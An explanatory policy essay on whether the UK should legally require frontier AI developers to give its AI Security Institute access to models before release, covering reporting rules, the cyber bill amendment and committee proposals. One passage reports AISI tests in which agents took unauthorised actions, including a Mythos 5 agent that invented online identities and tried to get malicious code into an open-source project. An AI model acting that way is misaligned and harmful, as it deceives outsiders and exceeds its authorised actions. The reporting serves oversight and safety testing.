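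Testers with enough access can repeat the developer's evaluations and run others that the developer did not think of. They may need a version of the model without safeguards. If the public version fails to explain how to make a toxin, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may be blocking an answer that a criminal could find a way to get. Anthropic gave government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could measure the underlying ability, develop attacks on an easy target and then refine them against stronger defences.

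The documents Anthropic provided improved this testing, so in practice reports and access work well together. If a developer listed its evaluations, testers would also see what it had not tested. Without such a list, they may spend scarce time repeating work the developer has already done well.

Outside testing is not always independent, although AISI at least has public funding. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, concluded that external reviews of the companies' models were "far from independent".

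### Compulsory reporting in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act makes compute reporting compulsory. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers must also record the compute and time they used for training, and give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

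In the United States, by contrast, President Biden's executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above its own, higher threshold, including planned ones, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, CIO Dive reported in May 2026. Those disclosures are closer to the Seoul frameworks than to a training run report.

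OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* that month in response to the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers model reporting, among other regulatory obligations. The UK is a smaller market than the EU and would have had less power to insist on such reports. But collecting compute figures was clearly practical, and a developer that already records them for the EU could send the UK government a copy with little extra work.

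## Whether access should be required by law

When the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI in September 2026, no British law required the companies to do otherwise. That autumn more people called for statutory access, which is access that developers must give because a law requires it. The debate often ran together four separate measures:

- A duty to give access would make a developer let government testers use a model, for instance before release.
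- A duty to report would make it hand over information, such as compute figures, test results or details of incidents.
- A statutory basis for AISI would mean that Parliament wrote the institute and its functions into law.
- A power to stop a release would let officials block or delay a model.

Parliament could give AISI its own act, give testers a right of access, or create a power to stop releases, without doing the other two. An act would make AISI harder for a minister to close, but would not by itself have given it any more right to test Mythos 5.1 than it had. If testers had a right of access but nobody could stop a release, testers might discover that a model helps people make nerve agents and be able to do little except warn the developer and prepare. Officials who could stop a release but had no access to the model would have to rely on the developer's account of it.

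### From a promise of binding rules to a defence of voluntary access

The government had already raised the idea of statutory reporting for large models in its March 2023 white paper. Labour, then in opposition, took up the idea in February 2024, when Peter Kyle told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary arrangements with a statutory code and make companies share their test data. The party's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

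After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim but did not list a bill. In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, said legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In a Lords debate that month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a peer recalled that the committee had called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models. The peer also warned ministers against rules that would shut out smaller companies or limit open-source development.

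The government did not introduce the bill. In 2025 ministers began to discuss a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which caused further delay. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but the government did not back it. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), was still calling for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee was mostly worried about discrimination, privacy and redress, so its bill would deal more with how organisations use AI than with who has access to a model before release.

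By then ministers were defending the voluntary system on its merits. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Kanishka Narayan on 8 July 2026 whether it was satisfactory to depend on American goodwill. Narayan replied that the UK was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained such access by statute. He said the UK had won it through "capability, not statute", meaning that the companies co-operated because AISI was good at testing. He did not rule out a statutory footing "at some point", but first wanted to know whether a change would put the access at risk.

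Maynard also questioned how good the access was. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was too short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. But he called the access "very tenuous" and agreed with Maynard that the UK could not stop a release.

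Narayan had asked MPs to judge the system by its results. Two months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI, which is a poor result. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The amendment to the cyber bill

The nearest thing to legislation came in October, in a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government had introduced the bill in November 2025, and the King's Speech of May 2026 carried it over to the next session (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). It amends 2018 regulations that impose security and incident-reporting duties on essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, and on some online businesses, such as cloud providers and search engines (Travers Smith, *The UK's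 new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that its stated purpose was to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, so ministers would settle much of the practical detail in regulations, which usually get less scrutiny than a bill.

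Smith (2026) described the same clause much more critically in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On her account, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could come within the scheme as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

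These accounts are compatible, because a government can want a power for a narrow purpose and still draft it broadly. Smith's worry about breadth is fair, since the clause leaves so much to later regulations. Its application to foreign companies is less remarkable than her headline suggests, because the 2018 regulations already covered overseas cloud providers and search engines with British customers. She also wrote that the following Monday would probably be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause. But Parliament had not finished with the bill by 30 November, when the government was still promising to table another amendment.

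The clause is a weak substitute for a right to test models before release. The supplier route depends on an essential service already using a model, and by then the model has been released. Officials might argue that a supplier's next, unreleased model is also covered, but the regulations would have to support that reading. Later events also suggest that the government never intended the clause to provide a right to test before release. A month after the government tabled it, a Commons committee still listed statutory access as missing, and in December the business secretary rejected compulsory pre-release testing.

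The bill had not become law by the end of November, when the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government "will pass" it.

### What the committees and the head of MI6 wanted

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It also planned to assess the cyber bill's new protections against what it heard, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

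The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs praised AISI's work but found voluntary co-operation insufficient, because a company can still launch a model that AISI has not tested, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when the government disputes its view that a model is safe. They identified ten gaps in the UK's framework and made recommendations on each. One gap is the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others concern independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

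The committee also wanted controls on how developers train and contain models and use them internally before release. These would cover models that a right of access shortly before public launch would miss. The MPs suggested that the UK might also need targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They asked the government to explain how all its laws would fit together, which is sensible because the cyber bill by then covered some of what an AI bill would cover.

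Other proposals were narrower. In September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). She included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, though it is unclear whether she meant a legal one.

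In the table, a dash means that published accounts of the proposal do not mention the measure.

| Proposal | Access | Reporting | AISI in statute | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's plans in 2024 | Yes, by making voluntary agreements binding | Yes, test data | Arm's-length body | – |
| Cyber bill amendment, October 2026 | Inspection and testing of some suppliers | Incidents, under the wider bill | – | Sanctions for refusing to comply |
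| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Yes | Incidents and safety evidence | Not among its ten gaps | Yes |
| Peers, September 2026 | – | – | – | Emergency shutdown |
| Metreweli, December 2026 | Yes, for independent researchers | – | – | – |

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November about the growing risks from AI. Burnham asked them to publish the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day. On access, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but did not announce a duty to accept it.

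### The argument for a law

The case for statutory access has three premises. The first is that government needs to test models before release, which AISI's work in 2026 supports. Over four days in July it ran 122 tests of AI agents with internet access, and in ten of them the agents took actions nobody had authorised, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do, so the results don't show how often this would happen to ordinary customers. A law would have to define access carefully, because testers could not run an experiment like this one if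 developers were required to supply only the public version, without tools or permission to disable safeguards.

Narayan told Maynard that officials pass what AISI learns to national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which use it to protect critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to test models before release, even if nobody can block the release. Metreweli's comparison with aircraft and medicines implies a stronger power, since regulators in those industries can refuse approval.

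The next premise is that developers can withdraw voluntary access, which has been hard to dispute since September 2026. AISI apparently regained the possibility of early access within weeks, but that was because the US government changed its position.

The last premise, that Parliament could secure access by making it a condition of selling AI in Britain, holds only if the developer wants to sell the model there. Byrne replied to the government in December that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country. He is right about the law, and foreign companies in many industries accept British rules in order to sell to British customers. But Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a condition on British sales would not have applied to it. Such a condition would also have little effect on a Chinese developer that posts an open-weight model online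 for anyone to download.

Parliament could instead apply the duty to the company, requiring any developer with British customers to give AISI access to all its frontier models, including those it does not sell in Britain. This would cover Mythos 5.1. But if the US government ordered a developer not to give access, the developer would have to break one government's rules or withdraw all its products from Britain.

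### The argument against

Opponents start from Britain's dependence on foreign models, which nobody in the debate seriously disputes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself writes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

The argument then depends on developers or Washington withholding models in response to a British law. On the BBC on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, relied on this assumption when he rejected compulsory testing. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He added that no single country could pass such a law on its own, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (2026). Parliament could pass one, so Reynolds presumably meant that a country with no leading developers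 of its own could not make such a law work.

The best evidence on what developers do comes from GovAI's study *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in the UK, or about 26 models, and 11% in the EU. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation. So companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules.

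The details give Reynolds less support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Meta had the highest rate, at about 15% of its UK releases. Complying with those rules can mean changing how a company builds its product. A duty to lend AISI a model for a few weeks is a different kind of burden, and the leading developers have already lent models voluntarily. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. Companies delayed or withheld no public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026, which Smith overlooks in citing the 7% figure as proof that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access.

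GovAI also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any models. This is only mildly reassuring about AI-specific rules, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for just ten months of the period studied and the EU could not yet enforce them. Developers might also treat a small market worse than the EU for imposing similar rules.

The US government is the more serious concern. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, and they point to the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Supporters of a law can reply that Britain had no such law when the White House imposed those controls and later asked companies to bypass AISI, so going without one did not protect British access. But a law could still make matters worse, because an administration that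 already thinks in terms of "American companies" could treat compulsory testing as a reason to impose further limits.

The remaining premise is that a law would damage AISI's working relationship with developers. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials feared a new regulator could cost AISI its early access to American models. This concern has some basis. Anthropic has given testers unprotected versions of its systems and told them about weaknesses in its safeguards, and a company facing possible penalties might share only what the law listed. Mulani and Whittlestone had a similar worry about compulsory reporting. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving enforcement to a separate body and leaving AISI as a technical adviser, although the regulator officials feared would also have been separate from AISI. A reserve power would probably do less harm, because developers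 would keep their present arrangements with AISI and the duty would apply only to one that refused access to a model it was offering in Britain.

Most of these objections are weaker against a duty to report. A developer could comply without giving British testers access to the model, and it already keeps compute records for the EU. The US government would have less reason to object, though it might still oppose a company sending another government details of an unreleased system.

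The government prefers to seek an international agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. If the United States signed, developers would no longer have to choose between two governments. It is unclear whether it would sign, and a compact agreed late in 2027 would come too late for several generations of models. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish.
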